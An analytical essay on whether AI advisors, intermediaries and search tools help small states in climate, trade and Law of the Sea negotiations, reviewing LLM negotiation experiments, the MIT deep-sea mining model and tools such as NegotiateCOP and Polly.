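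AI agents responded more sensibly to leverage when it was given to them as a number. In some of the negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, one side lost 10% of the value with each round of delay and the other lost 60%, and both knew this. Buyers got 71% of the surplus when they lost less from delay than sellers did, and 40% when they lost more. The theoretical predictions were 91% and 13%, so the actual difference was about two fifths of the predicted one. The side that lost more from delay therefore did better than predicted. However, all these agents would have got nothing without a deal, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents exploit a better alternative.

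Newer models can also exploit proposal power, as GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 did in the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues. The finding that AI agents ignore leverage therefore seems to apply mostly to small models that were given a vague description of their leverage.

The PieArena experiments provide little evidence on this question because they did not vary how good each side's alternative was. They do show that most models avoid deals worse than their best alternative. Even ERNIE 4.5, the worst of the 13 in this respect, did so 95% of the time.

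AI agents may give opening offers too much weight. When copies of a model bargained with each other, Ríos and colleagues found that the first offer strongly predicted the final price, with rank correlations of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers often opened at 50 or another round number regardless of what the item had cost them, which has the advantage of hiding their limit from the buyer. But part of the correlation may be an artefact, because the researchers measured both prices relative to the same randomly chosen limits. The two measures would then move together even if every seller opened at 50 and every sale closed at 48.

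If the effect is real, a weak party could benefit from making the first offer, which requires no structural power. At a climate summit, the closest equivalent is writing the first draft of a text. An AI advisor could help a three-person delegation finish a draft in time, though the chair may still choose someone else's as the starting point.

### Simulated talks between several countries

Almost all of these experiments involved two parties and a sale or a contract. Even in Project Deal, people risked only a few dollars on each item. Nobody could form a coalition or veto a deal between others, so the results provide little evidence about the situations in which small states have had the most influence.

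*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) comes somewhat closer to multilateral negotiation. It simulates six imaginary countries negotiating tariffs and shares of each other's imports over five years. A deal between two countries affects the rest. For example, if a country buys 20% of a product from one supplier and 40% from each of two others, then promises the first 30%, the other two fall to 35% each. Exporters can also promise more than they can deliver.

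All the AI agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, but with different software around it. In each game, one type of agent controlled three countries and another type controlled the other three. Scores combined growth, unemployment, inflation, the trade balance and whether countries met their import and export targets. Agents that were only told to reason step by step reached agreement 75% of the time and scored 57.1. The best agents, which also kept records of how their deals had turned out and how other countries behaved, reached agreement 85% of the time and scored 68.8.

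In a separate test, the best agents played 20 consecutive games. Those that kept their records from one game to the next improved from 58.2 to 73.2, while those that started each game afresh reached 65.2. If this carries over to real negotiations, an AI advisor will be more useful to a government that can tell it how past agreements worked out. That would favour countries with good archives and stable teams. Kong and colleagues designed both the simulation and the winning software, so the two may suit each other unusually well. They also acknowledge that the advantage may not transfer to simpler bargaining.

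The simulation also shows that the number of agreements can be a misleading measure of success. Some agents agreed in friendly but vague language that produced no valid commitment, and others signed valid deals that delivered little because the exporter lacked capacity. A climate finance pledge can fail for either reason. An advisor that helps a small delegation reach agreement more often may not help it much unless the advisor also checks whether the other side can keep its promises.

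*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds games from the position papers of a climate negotiation exercise. Pairs of players make binding promises to each other, and some goals count only if every necessary promise is in place, much like a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have joined. The players are planning and learning algorithms rather than language models, and they have access to everyone's exact preferences.

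Three of the algorithms evaluated possible deals differently. One counted only the immediate gain, one was built on the assumption that outcomes favorable to it would happen anyway, and one on the assumption that others would carry out credible threats. None did best in every kind of game. A system that is excellent at haggling over prices may therefore be mediocre at advising a delegation on whom to approach first and which promise to secure early, so rankings from two-party sales could be a poor guide to choosing an advisor for a summit.

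Other simulations reproduce different parts of a summit. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), idealised countries choose climate policies every year from 2016 to 2085, and they make agreements and carry them out in separate steps. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) uses language models to replay the coalition talks after the 2019 Flemish election. It traces each clause of the simulated agreement to a party's manifesto and compares the result with the agreement the real parties signed.

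Researchers could replay a past climate summit in the same way, giving one delegation a stronger model in some runs and a weaker one in others. This would provide the repeated trials that real summits can't. The simulated delegates would need realistic reasons to fear losing aid or trade. Otherwise, the experiment would leave out much of the pressure that small states face.

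## Analysis shared by all sides: from the Law of the Sea model to AI intermediaries

Delegations could use one analysis that all of them accept, instead of each relying on its own advisor. UN negotiators did this in the late 1970s with a computer model of deep-sea mining, and it seems to have helped them agree on what miners should pay. An AI intermediary can do more than a shared model because each party can tell it things that the others don't know. In a recent experiment, people accepted most of such an intermediary's proposals, but the proposals almost never changed the price they had already agreed on.

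### A mining model in the Law of the Sea talks

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in December 1973 to write rules for nearly every use of the oceans. One subject was manganese nodules, lumps of deep-seabed ore that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1967 Malta's UN ambassador, Arvid Pardo, had proposed treating the deep seabed as the "Common Heritage of Mankind", as Kikugawa (1999) recounts in *A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation*. Developing countries generally welcomed the idea, but industrialised countries, which had the means to mine the nodules, were less enthusiastic.

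Under the planned treaty, miners would pay an International Seabed Authority that represented all countries. *Financial Arrangements* (1979), by Mati Pal, secretary of the group that negotiated these payments, describes the options. Miners could pay fees before they produced anything, a royalty on their sales whether or not they made a profit, or a share of their profits. Early fees would give the Authority money to start with, but a miner would lose that money if the project failed.

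The two sides also disagreed about the risks. Developing countries argued that an international authority would be more dependable than an unstable national government, while the miners replied that nobody knew how a new body would behave. Such disagreements can make a deal easier. Suppose a miner can pay either a fixed $20 million a year or a profit share that comes to $30 million in good years and nothing in bad ones. If the miner expects half the years to be good, it expects the profit share to average $15 million a year. If the Authority expects four good years in five, it expects an average of $24 million. Both therefore prefer the profit share. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that James Sebenius's study of these talks considered such differences in probability estimates and risk aversion.

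To find such trades, negotiators needed a common estimate of what a mine would earn. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under J. D. Nyhart, a professor of management and ocean engineering, had built a model that calculated this. As Doelling (1978) explains in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*, a user entered facts such as the depth of the site and the distance to port. The model then calculated which pumps, pipes and ships the mine would need, what they would cost, and finally the cash flow for each year. In the standard case, a mine that raised three million tons of nodules a year cost about $560 million before it earned anything, and then $100 million a year to run. It brought in $258 million a year and returned 18% on the investment.

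The model could also show what the project was worth at the outset to investors who required a particular annual return.

| Return that investors require | Value of the project |
|---|---|
| 8% | $349 million |
| 12% | $145 million |
| 16% | $36 million |
| 20% | −$24 million |
| 24% | −$59 million |

The model could not show which row was right. Pal asked whether a fair return was 1%, 15% or 30%, and doubted that anybody had the answer. Tommy Koh, the Singaporean ambassador who chaired the group, considered the amounts a political question that the parties had to settle by bargaining.

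The same was true of a dispute over refining. Industrialised countries would not let the Authority tax metal processing on their own territory, so the parties had to decide how much of a company's profit came from the sea. Koh suggested 40%. The costs in MIT's standard case support anything from 19% to 36%, depending on whether one counts transport and whether one uses investment or running costs.

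### Why delegations accepted it

Developing countries had good reason to distrust the model. It came from an American university. Doelling's brief recommends it to mining companies and describes seabed mining as a way for the United States to rely less on imported minerals.

Several features probably made up for this. Nyhart's team had produced more than 75% of the cost estimates independently of the four main mining consortia, although their representatives reviewed earlier drafts. Users could change almost all of the inputs, so a delegate who doubted the nickel price could enter another one and see how the results changed. The results also gave each side some support. An 18% return supported the developing countries' view that there would be profits to share, but the return roughly halved if revenue fell by a quarter, which supported the miners' view that the business was risky.

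Nyhart and Dauer (1986), in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention*, call this an "ordained model", one that the parties accept but did not build. They report that many of the interests at the conference used it.

According to Pal, the parties had largely agreed by the end of 1978 that payments before production would be small and that most of the money would come later. Sebenius (1984), in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, analyses the detailed agreement on mining finance that followed. It is hard to say how much the model contributed to these agreements. Pal mentions it only once, to cite its finding that a project financed with more debt earns a higher rate of return. The people who credit it most were close to it. Nyhart led the team that built it, and Sebenius wrote analysis for the same talks. Ehrenfeld, in *Developing a Communication-Oriented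 Ontology for Using Computer Modeling in Negotiation*, calls its use at the conference successful, but was a colleague of the team at MIT.

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four policy negotiations in which models played a part, including the Law of the Sea negotiations. Models that seemed independent and credible could do some of a mediator's work. They shaped the agenda and helped the parties learn and find joint gains. They also helped the parties save face, because a delegation could say it had changed its position because of the model's results, which is easier than conceding to an opponent. This should appeal to a minister who has publicly promised not to give way.

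Sebenius also found that models may be irrelevant when the parties' basic values clash, and he titled the part of the book on mining finance "Agreement in the small, disagreement in the large". The fate of the treaty seems to support this finding. Many industrialised countries had wanted an authority that did little more than register or license miners, while some developing countries wanted one that could mine the seabed itself, and no estimate of profits could settle that disagreement. In 1982 the United States, by then under the Reagan administration, rejected the whole convention, including the financial terms.

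In 1994 the United States and other countries agreed to amend the seabed rules, which won the convention much wider acceptance. The amendment requires payments to stay within the range usual for mining on land, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Payment Regime Workshop #3* (2017). But the United States had still not joined the convention by March 2026, as Wang (2026) told a congressional commission. Shared analysis can thus help weaker countries get reasonable terms written into a treaty, but it can't stop a powerful country from refusing to join.

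### Improving a deal after signing it

The mining model worked from engineering and prices, so no party had to reveal secrets. But many trades depend on things that only one party knows, such as how urgently it needs the money. In 1985 Raiffa proposed the "post-settlement settlement" as a way to use such information with less risk. The parties first reach a deal in the usual way. A neutral third party then speaks to each in confidence and proposes a new deal, which replaces the first only if both accept it.

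Suppose the island state and the donor from the earlier example have signed the halfway deal, which is worth 5 points to each. Each now tells the neutral party its priority, which is speed for the island and reporting for the donor. The neutral party proposes fast access with frequent reporting, worth 8 to the island and 7 to the donor. Both accept, but if either had refused, both would have kept their 5 points.

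If the island had revealed its priority to the donor before signing, the donor could have demanded up to 5 points in return for the better package. After signing, the donor can demand at most 3, because the island can fall back on the 5 it already has. If a neutral party makes the only proposal, the donor can't demand any points. The island therefore risks less of its information rent by waiting until after signing to reveal its priority.

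An auction experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite suggests that people become more open once the price is settled. Suppliers knew which project location a buyer would like best. Those asked before the auction, when a recommendation could have pushed the price down, recommended that location 42% of the time. Winning suppliers asked afterwards recommended it 94% of the time.

A sceptic could reply that the second stage is just another negotiation, in which each party has a better fallback and still wants as much as it can get. Some earlier research found that better fallbacks can make people less open. Theory doesn't settle the matter, because merely adding a mediator gives rational opponents no reason to be honest with it, but a well-designed mediator can still help. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) starts from the theoretical result that a mediator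 can make peace more likely even if it knows less than the two opponents and can't enforce anything.

### An AI that hears both sides

Yang and Nyarko tested the idea with a language model as the neutral party. In January 2026 they recruited 344 people in the United States to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. In half of the experiment, the negotiation ended when the pair reached a deal. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for about three minutes and then wrote a new proposal. It had access only to what people chose to tell it and their messages to each other, not to their confidential instructions.

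Both people accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. People who had the AI rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.90 for those without it, a difference of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). They also considered the deal fairer.

The AI kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay, who would handle the transfer and what the seller would guarantee. Only 16% of these pairs had written any extra terms into their own deals, and most of those merely restated the price or who would own the domain. The AI therefore improved the deals while almost never changing how much money each side got.

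There is little sign that participants held back in the first stage because they expected an AI to tidy up the deal afterwards. They knew in advance that they would talk to an AI, but their first deals contained extra terms slightly more often than the other group's (16% compared with 10%).

It is less clear how much value the AI created, because Yang and Nyarko measured how people felt, not what the deals were worth to them. The pairs without AI had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention, or from hearing that the system looks for "win-win" improvements. Participants also lost nothing by refusing, and the most anyone could earn was $6. No domain would actually be transferred, so it was easy to accept a clause about who pays the transfer fee.

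Earlier software for the same purpose did much worse. Negotiators put numbers on their preferences beforehand, and the software calculated better packages from those numbers. The table includes the largest test of Inspire, a web-based system that researchers have used widely.

| System | Pairs in the comparison | Pairs that entered the second stage | Pairs that adopted a new deal |
|---|---|---|---|
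| Rangaswamy and Shell's software (1997) | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Inspire (2016 study) | 163 | 52 | 21 |
| AI interviews (Yang and Nyarko) | 75 | 75 | 65 |

The gap between Inspire's 13% success rate and the AI's 87% exaggerates the progress. All 163 Inspire pairs had deals that the software could show to be inefficient, and 21 measurably improved theirs. The newer experiment's 65 successes were proposals that people liked. Two thirds of the Inspire pairs also never entered the second stage, whereas every pair with the AI received a proposal automatically. Of the Inspire pairs that did enter the second stage, 40% improved their deal.

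Even so, language models seem to remove some obstacles. Inspire did not let people revise the numbers they had entered, even though their preferences had changed while they negotiated. Users of the 1997 system said that going back to the other side revived the unpleasant part of bargaining. An interview with a language model picks up what people want now, and nobody has to face the other side again. This could suit small delegations that have never written down their priorities, since answering questions is easier than filling in a table of weights.

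### Evidence from groups

Negotiators at a summit need one text that many parties can accept, which is closer to what the Habermas Machine is designed to produce. This system, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, collects the private opinions of people who disagree and drafts a statement for the whole group. Yang and Nyarko report that participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's, and that the groups moved towards agreement.

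A chair who has to merge forty submissions into one paragraph could use a similar tool. But endorsing a statement doesn't commit a participant to anything, while a delegate who endorses a paragraph may commit a government to pay for something. Delegates also have instructions, so a well-written draft can't change their position as easily as it might change a private citizen's. And a system that looks for wording most people like may drop a demand that matters greatly to five small island states. Under consensus those states could still object, but they would be opposing a text that carries the authority of a supposedly neutral machine.

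### What changes with 190 parties

Unanimous acceptance becomes much harder to get as the number of parties grows. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, about 93% of individuals accepted the AI's proposal. If 190 countries each accepted with that probability, independently of one another, all 190 would accept about once in two million attempts. Ten coalitions would all accept 47% of the time. The calculation is crude, because most countries don't care about most paragraphs, and a country that stays silent doesn't block a consensus. But it suggests that an AI intermediary would work better between coalitions, or on a paragraph that concerns only a few countries, than on a whole summit package.

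Somebody also has to choose the system. About 150 countries took part in the Law of the Sea talks, so having many parties need not prevent them from sharing a model. But Nyhart and Dauer point out that the choice of what to model also determines what counts. Manganese made up 27% of the nodules in MIT's standard case, yet the model assumed no income from it. The International Seabed Authority has since hired another MIT group to compare payment systems (MIT Materials Systems Laboratory, *Development of an Economic Model*, 2022). Thaler (2024), in *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more sense, fewer dollars*, found the manganese prices in the newer model puzzling. In November 2023, delegates discussed whether to analyse environmental costs before deciding on any financial model (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). A country that worries mainly about damage to its fisheries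 gains little from a neutral calculation of mining profits.

One remedy is for the parties to build the model together. According to Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, using models well in a dispute requires all parties to accept their use, understand them at some level and feel that they own the process. Samarasan adds that technical experts are no better than politicians at ignoring their own interests, so leaving the model to them makes it look more objective than it is. But a delegation of three has nobody to spare for months of modelling, and Nyhart and Dauer warn that those who build a model may shut others out. Samarasan suggests giving negotiators a simplified version that they can operate themselves. An AI advisor could run a shared model with a small state's own assumptions and explain why the answer changes.

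A language model is harder to check than the mining model was. Nyhart's team published the starting values of almost 200 variables, and anyone could change one and run the calculation again. Nobody can list the assumptions behind a paragraph that a language model proposes. Delegations would have to judge the language model by its record, which so far comes only from web domains and discussion groups.

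An AI intermediary has to keep the secrets each side tells it. Legal scholars disagree about whether a company can owe real loyalty to its users while serving its shareholders. Yang and Nyarko consider this less of a problem when the system serves two people in a single sale and makes no money from what they say. It would be a larger problem if the users were governments and one of them could put pressure on the company. Even an intermediary that never repeats what it is told reveals something through its proposals. If it suggests faster payments in return for more reports, the donor can guess that the island asked for speed, and will remember this at the next summit.

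### Whether a weak first deal becomes permanent

A post-settlement settlement protects whatever each side has already won. This protection lets people speak freely, but it also preserves gains won through structural power. Suppose the donor has pushed the island into a worse version of the halfway deal, worth 4 points to the island and 6 to the donor. The better package is still worth 15 points in total, and the two sides can transfer points. The table shows the result if a neutral party divides the additional gain equally.

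| When the neutral party makes its proposal | Island state | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 6 |
| After the first deal | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Before any deal | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The island gains 2.5 points from a proposal after the first deal, but it is still 2 points behind the donor. A proposal before any deal would give them equal scores, because both have the same best alternative. The donor prefers to wait, since it gets 8.5 points instead of 7.5. The island would do better with an early proposal, but it would have to reveal its priorities when doing so is most dangerous, and the donor has no reason to agree to the procedure.

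A small state might therefore press for a public model like the one at the Law of the Sea conference before the main bargain, since states don't have to reveal secrets to use it, and accept a confidential intermediary only afterwards. Summits don't have time for the second step when the closing session begins hours after the final text appears. The technical meetings between summits would suit it better, provided that the small states can send someone.

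## AI tools that delegations use now

Most of the AI tools that small delegations use today search public documents, compare countries' published positions and help with speeches. They are much simpler than an intermediary that is given every side's confidential information. Governments, NGOs and a startup have built several of them for weaker delegations, and many diplomats use ChatGPT. The organisers report that users are satisfied, but the evidence comes from feedback and interviews and doesn't show whether anyone got better terms.

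### Germany's tools for the plastics and climate talks

GIZ, the German government's development agency, built an app called NegotiateAI to help delegations analyze countries' written positions in the talks on a UN treaty against plastic pollution. Germany's environment ministry supported the project. The positions were stored in an unstructured database on a UN website. Some delegations had only two experts to read what dozens of people read for other countries, according to GIZ's *Negotiate more effectively with AI*. Users can ask questions in several languages, compare positions, request summaries, track changes to the draft treaty and look for potential allies with similar aims. The database also includes research papers and policy briefs, according to the Living Library. The app is free, and its code is public.

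GIZ improved the app in time for the August 2025 session in Geneva, which more than 160 countries attended. The session ended without an agreement (De-la-Torre and Walker, 2026, *Deadlock at INC-5.2*), so it produced no treaty to compare with what the app's users had wanted.

NegotiateCOP applies the same idea to the climate talks. According to *Small delegations, big impact*, from the German development ministry (BMZ), the data labs of three ministries (development, foreign affairs and environment) and of GIZ built it with the consulting firm PD and the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations (CEMUNE). Negotiators from Germany and from developing countries helped design it. The tool has a search page that picks out each country's main demands and "red lines", a page that compares positions, and a chatbot that answers questions about the documents.

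Germany launched the tool, a prototype, at COP30 in November 2025. Johannes Jacob, a data scientist with the German delegation who designed it, told the Associated Press that it could help delegations such as those of El Salvador and Ivory Coast process hundreds of documents. He described the result as "leveling the playing field" (Delgado, 2025, *Use of artificial intelligence both praised and criticized at COP30 climate talks*). Jacob was expressing a hope for the tool, not reporting a finding about its effects.

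NegotiateCOP is open to everyone, so a large delegation can use it to look up a small state's red lines. This probably matters little, because a published red line is what a country wants others to believe it will refuse, which may be far from its reservation value. Large delegations also already had people to read the documents that state these positions, so free software should help smaller teams more with this reading.

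Germany also negotiates in these talks as part of the EU, which raises the same conflict of interest as donors' consultants did at the WTO. The design reduces the problem somewhat because, according to BMZ, users don't have to register and the site doesn't store their questions.

### Following one paragraph through the submissions

Suppose a delegate at COP29 in 2024 wanted to propose that every country's climate target cover all sectors of its economy, and needed to know who would support this. The proposal would have belonged under the agenda item on the features of national climate targets. Parties and coalitions had sent in 14 submissions on that item by 18 November. UNFCCC's *Compilation of in-session submissions* (2024) reproduces them one after another.

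A tool like NegotiateCOP would start by collecting the relevant documents from the UN climate secretariat's public portal. According to UNFCCC's *Submissions and statements*, the portal holds parties' submissions since July 2014, and its search covers their full text. A delegate could therefore search for "all sectors" without AI, but would miss a submission that used the more common term "economy-wide" instead.

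Semantic search avoids this problem. The software typically converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the delegate's question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. A language model then reads those passages and describes each party's position.

Mistakes are most likely in this last step, because diplomatic texts rarely give a plain yes or no. The wordings below are invented but typical of the problem.

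| What a submission might say | Hasty reading | Better reading |
|---|---|---|
| Targets should move towards covering all sectors over time | Supports | Might support a later deadline |
| Developed countries should cover all sectors | Supports | Supports the rule for others only |
| The existing guidance is sufficient | No position | Probably opposes any new paragraph |
| Nothing about sectors | Opposes | Unknown |

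If the model reads each submission correctly 95% of the time, it gets all 14 right only about half the time. A delegate should ask it to quote the sentence that supports each answer. Checking the quotes for 14 submissions takes minutes. Across several hundred submissions, the same error rate would produce a dozen or more mistakes, and a small team would have time to check only the countries it plans to approach.

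The tool also has to count countries correctly. The 14 submissions covered more than 100 countries because they included submissions from the African Group, the Arab Group, the EU and the Like-Minded Developing Countries. Egypt belongs to three of these four groups, so adding up the groups' memberships would count it three times. A member may also support a paragraph less strongly than its group does.

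The 14 did not include the Alliance of Small Island States or the group of least developed countries, two coalitions that represent many of the smallest delegations. They may have stated their views in the room or in earlier documents, but a tool that relied on this compilation would have found nothing from them. Writing a submission takes staff time, so the delegations that most need such a tool may be the ones whose positions are hardest to find with it. That would make it harder for them to find one another.

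Some of this help is available without AI. Before COP30, Carbon Brief analysed nearly 100 submissions and published a free table of who wanted what at the summit. With the AI tools, a delegate can also ask about any paragraph, in many languages, and include documents that arrive after the summit starts.

### Tools for African and young negotiators

The African Group of Negotiators Experts Support (AGNES), which advises the African countries' joint negotiating group, has an assistant called *ClimateAction-AI* that does more than search. It provides briefs for particular meetings and explains draft text. It also suggests "negotiation moves" and short statements for delegates to read out in the room. It is an AI advisor in the full sense because it recommends what to do as well as reporting what others have said.

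The AGNES assistant draws on a library of UN climate decisions and other documents. When the library supports a point, the assistant shows the source below the answer. Otherwise, it gives general background without a citation. This helps delegates see quickly which claims to check. AGNES gives no figures on who uses the assistant or how good its suggestions are.

A shared assistant may also help a coalition stay united, because separate advisors might tell some members to leave, while one that looks for Africa's interests is more likely to recommend the same position to all of them. But it could also hide real differences among more than fifty countries, such as those between oil exporters and countries that mainly want money for adaptation.

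In a July 2025 pilot at the UN climate secretariat's campus in Bonn, negotiators from nine African countries used AI to address such differences and prepare a common position. An AI facilitator interviewed them with structured questions, pointed out perspectives they had overlooked and combined their answers. CEMUNE ran the pilot with ComplexChaos, a startup whose founders described the pilot for the World Economic Forum. The facilitator was closer to an intermediary than to an advisor, though it worked among allies.

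The founders report that 91% of participants discovered something they would otherwise have missed, that empathy rose by 35% and that coordination took 60% less time. These figures come from feedback after the sessions, and the article doesn't give the number of participants, so the 91% could be as few as 10 people out of 11. There was also no comparison group, so some of the benefit may have come from working together on a shared position, which would probably help even without the software.

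Esther Mireku of Ghana's Environmental Protection Authority, one of the participants, said the tool helped users understand other people's perspectives as well as their own, "which makes compromise more achievable". Another participant, Sambou Kinteh of Gambia's environment ministry, said it felt like having someone else in the room. That may help a negotiator who usually prepares alone a great deal. However, the pilot covered preparation within a group of allies, and the article doesn't report whether the nine countries later kept to a common position or won anything with it.

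Young negotiators used Polly, an AI assistant, at the COP29 climate summit. GainForest, an environmental technology group, built it with the Youth Negotiators Academy, which trains people aged 18 to 35 for environmental talks. According to Hamzah and Cerilla's *Supporting Youth Negotiators at COPs*, the academy introduced Polly in a training module before the summit and gave participants a tip sheet. During the summit, Hamzah held daily office hours and gave one-to-one help to negotiators from 14 countries, most of whom did not speak English as their first language. They used Polly to understand technical concepts, analyse texts and draft statements.

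Emmanuel Elogima Vandi, a youth negotiator from Sierra Leone, called it "incredibly helpful" in the first week. Users asked for more recent UN documents and for material on specific topics. Recent documents matter because an assistant without the latest draft can give a confident answer about wording that negotiators have already deleted.

Human help may account for much of Polly's success, because a novice who sits down every day with someone who knows the software will get more out of it than one who receives a link. A month later, Polly's makers presented AI tools at a UN meeting on desertification and also demonstrated NotebookLM, a general product from Google. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Ai Negotation Tools and Technologies* (2024) records that GainForest's founder, David Dao, covered the tools' risks and limits and warned against letting technology "take away our voice".

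Summit hosts have begun to offer such tools too. Brazil's COP30 website had a chatbot, Macaozinho, that worked in more than 50 languages. It was mainly meant to explain the talks to the public, but COP30's *Meet Macaozinho, an AI chatbot specialising in global climate change* also suggests that delegations use it to track texts and find precedents. A delegation might prefer another source for precedents when the presidency's own compromise text is in dispute.

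### A slower start in trade

Trade negotiators had an AI tool before climate negotiators did. In 2018 the Brazilian branch of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC Brazil) launched the Cognitive Trade Advisor, which it developed with IBM. The tool analysed the text of trade agreements and answered negotiators' questions about them, to cut their preparation time. The project also involved UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and aimed to help countries with few resources.

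The AI advisor announced in 2018 doesn't seem to have changed much at the WTO. *Leveraging AI to Enhance Trade Negotiations at the WTO* (Zhuawu, 2025), published by the Commonwealth Secretariat, still presents it as a promising example, but relies on announcements from 2018 and mentions no users or results. The paper also states that AI "has not yet been incorporated into WTO negotiations". Individual delegations may still have used the advisor, and some surely use chatbots now.

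Zhuawu thinks AI could help developing countries forecast how a change in trade rules would affect them, prepare several options and translate documents. The paper's main example of AI in a negotiation is a business experiment by Keld Jensen. Two groups without AI ran out of time before agreeing. When one side had ChatGPT, they reached a deal just before the deadline, and when both had it, they finished early. Zhuawu doesn't say how many negotiations took place in each arrangement, and a faster deal isn't necessarily better for the weaker side.

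A tool like NegotiateCOP would be much less useful at the WTO, because most WTO negotiating documents are restricted and a public website can't search them. Member governments have access and could load the documents into a private system, but they would need one they trust with confidential material. Zhuawu also warns that AI can't pick up what happens behind the scenes, where members build much of their consensus.

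The paper recommends that Commonwealth developing countries and their trading partners invest together in technology and training, that people verify AI output, and that countries consider limiting AI to certain stages of a negotiation. Such limits are meant to avoid some of AI's pitfalls, but their effect on small states depends on the stage. A limit in the final days would remove help when texts change fastest and small teams are most tired. A limit during preparation would hurt small states even more, since rich members would still have their analysts. Zhuawu expects that countries with better AI may instead press for more use of it, to gain an advantage.

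### What diplomats in Geneva say

For the master's thesis *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, Foloppe (2025) interviewed three outside experts and diplomats from six countries' missions to the UN in Geneva, each with five or fewer diplomats. The experts came from the International Organisation of La Francophonie (OIF), which represents French-speaking countries; DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats; and Harvard. Each interview lasted 45 minutes to an hour.

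Most of the diplomats already used commercial products such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, despite concerns about confidentiality. They used these tools to summarise reports, draft speeches, recall countries' earlier positions and find possible partners. The table summarises their answers to the two most relevant questions.

| Interviewee | Does AI improve results? | Does it reduce power imbalances? |
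|---|---|---|
| Andorra | Yes, as an assistant | Not if bigger powers exploit it fully |
| Barbados | Yes | Yes |
| Central African Republic | It adds expertise and credibility | No |
| Latvia | It helps to identify compromises, not to achieve them | No |
| Malta | Yes | No |
| Nauru | Yes | Yes |
| OIF | Yes, especially in preparation | No |
| DiploFoundation | Yes, combined with human expertise | It may reinforce them |
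| Harvard professor | Yes, combined with human qualities | It is more likely to increase them |

Foloppe concludes that everyone interviewed considers results significantly better with AI. This is a little too strong, since Latvia's diplomat doubted that AI would help achieve difficult compromises, and the answer from the Central African Republic was about credibility. The interviews also record only beliefs, because none of the diplomats could compare the same negotiation with and without AI.

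Seven of the nine interviewees thought AI would not reduce power imbalances, mainly because large delegations can use it too and have more money and staff to exploit it. The doubts of DiploFoundation and OIF are somewhat more credible because both were developing AI tools for small missions at the time and so had a reason to be optimistic. But the interviewees were predicting AI's effect and had not observed it, and all nine interviews took place before the models of late 2025 and 2026 existed.

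The sample is small and partly self-selected. Only about a fifth of the missions that Foloppe contacted agreed to an interview, and several declined because they had no time. The sample therefore probably leaves out the busiest small missions, which might gain the most from AI. Foloppe interviewed nobody from a large delegation.

Nauru's diplomat came close to describing an effect of AI on a decision. The diplomat found AI fairly accurate at identifying a resolution's likely supporters and its advantages and drawbacks, and the country ended up co-signing a resolution. The diplomat from the Central African Republic said such predictions would have no influence because the ministry sets the position. Malta's diplomat expected them to matter on topics that are not a priority for the country. These answers suggest that AI advice may have the most influence where a government has given its delegate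 no instructions, which for a small state could be a large share of the agenda.

The diplomats also disagreed about when AI is safe to use. One recommended it only for subjects that the user knows well enough to catch mistakes, since an error could commit the country to something unintended. Another used it mainly for technical subjects, where the need for help is greatest. Both have a point, but this leaves small delegations in a difficult position, because their members cover many subjects and most often need advice on the ones where they are least able to check it.

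Time zones also make it hard for delegates to consult officials at home. Officials in Barbados are asleep during morning talks in Geneva, and officials in Nauru are asleep during the afternoon sessions. An AI advisor could answer a factual question at any hour, such as what the country said about a similar text two years ago, but it couldn't authorise the delegate to accept a new text.

### What a larger foreign ministry can do

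Germany has built these tools for others, but it could also build them for itself. Three of its ministries and its development agency have data labs that can build an AI system for a summit, whereas none of the small missions that Foloppe interviewed could afford to develop its own model. In principle, the German foreign ministry could run similar software on its embassies' confidential reports, and the public submissions would then be only a small part of what the system could search.

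In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who works on AI governance, proposes a team of AI agents that would work without being asked. One would follow publications and media in many languages and send a briefing at 7 a.m., another would analyse meetings, and a third would draft text in correct diplomatic language. Others would imitate foreign delegations, based on their past statements and votes, so that a diplomat could test a proposal before making it in public.

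Pérez-Hernández claims that three diplomats with well-configured agents can do work that used to need fifteen. This is plausible for reading, drafting and monitoring, but not for attending meetings. Pérez-Hernández also acknowledges that AI can't help diplomats build the trust that comes from talking in hallways and over dinners.

The proposal is based on early experiments, including simulated embassies, rather than on results from a foreign ministry. Under the proposal, governments would begin with pilots in low-stakes settings. Diplomats change posts every three or four years, so newcomers might benefit from an agent that searches the files for their country's position on the last draft. This would mostly help ministries that keep good records.

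### What public documents leave out

Tools that search submissions become less reliable as a summit goes on. At COP31, Australia, which led the negotiations, circulated the first draft of the overarching decision late on the Monday of the second week, according to Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test* (2026). Submissions written before the summit could not address that draft's wording. An AI advisor could guess each country's reaction from its earlier statements, but a delegate who had spoken to the other delegations that evening would know more.

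The AI announcement that Global Issues highlighted that day was a pledge to make AI more sustainable, with 80 endorsements and 271 commitments. It was unrelated to negotiators' tools.

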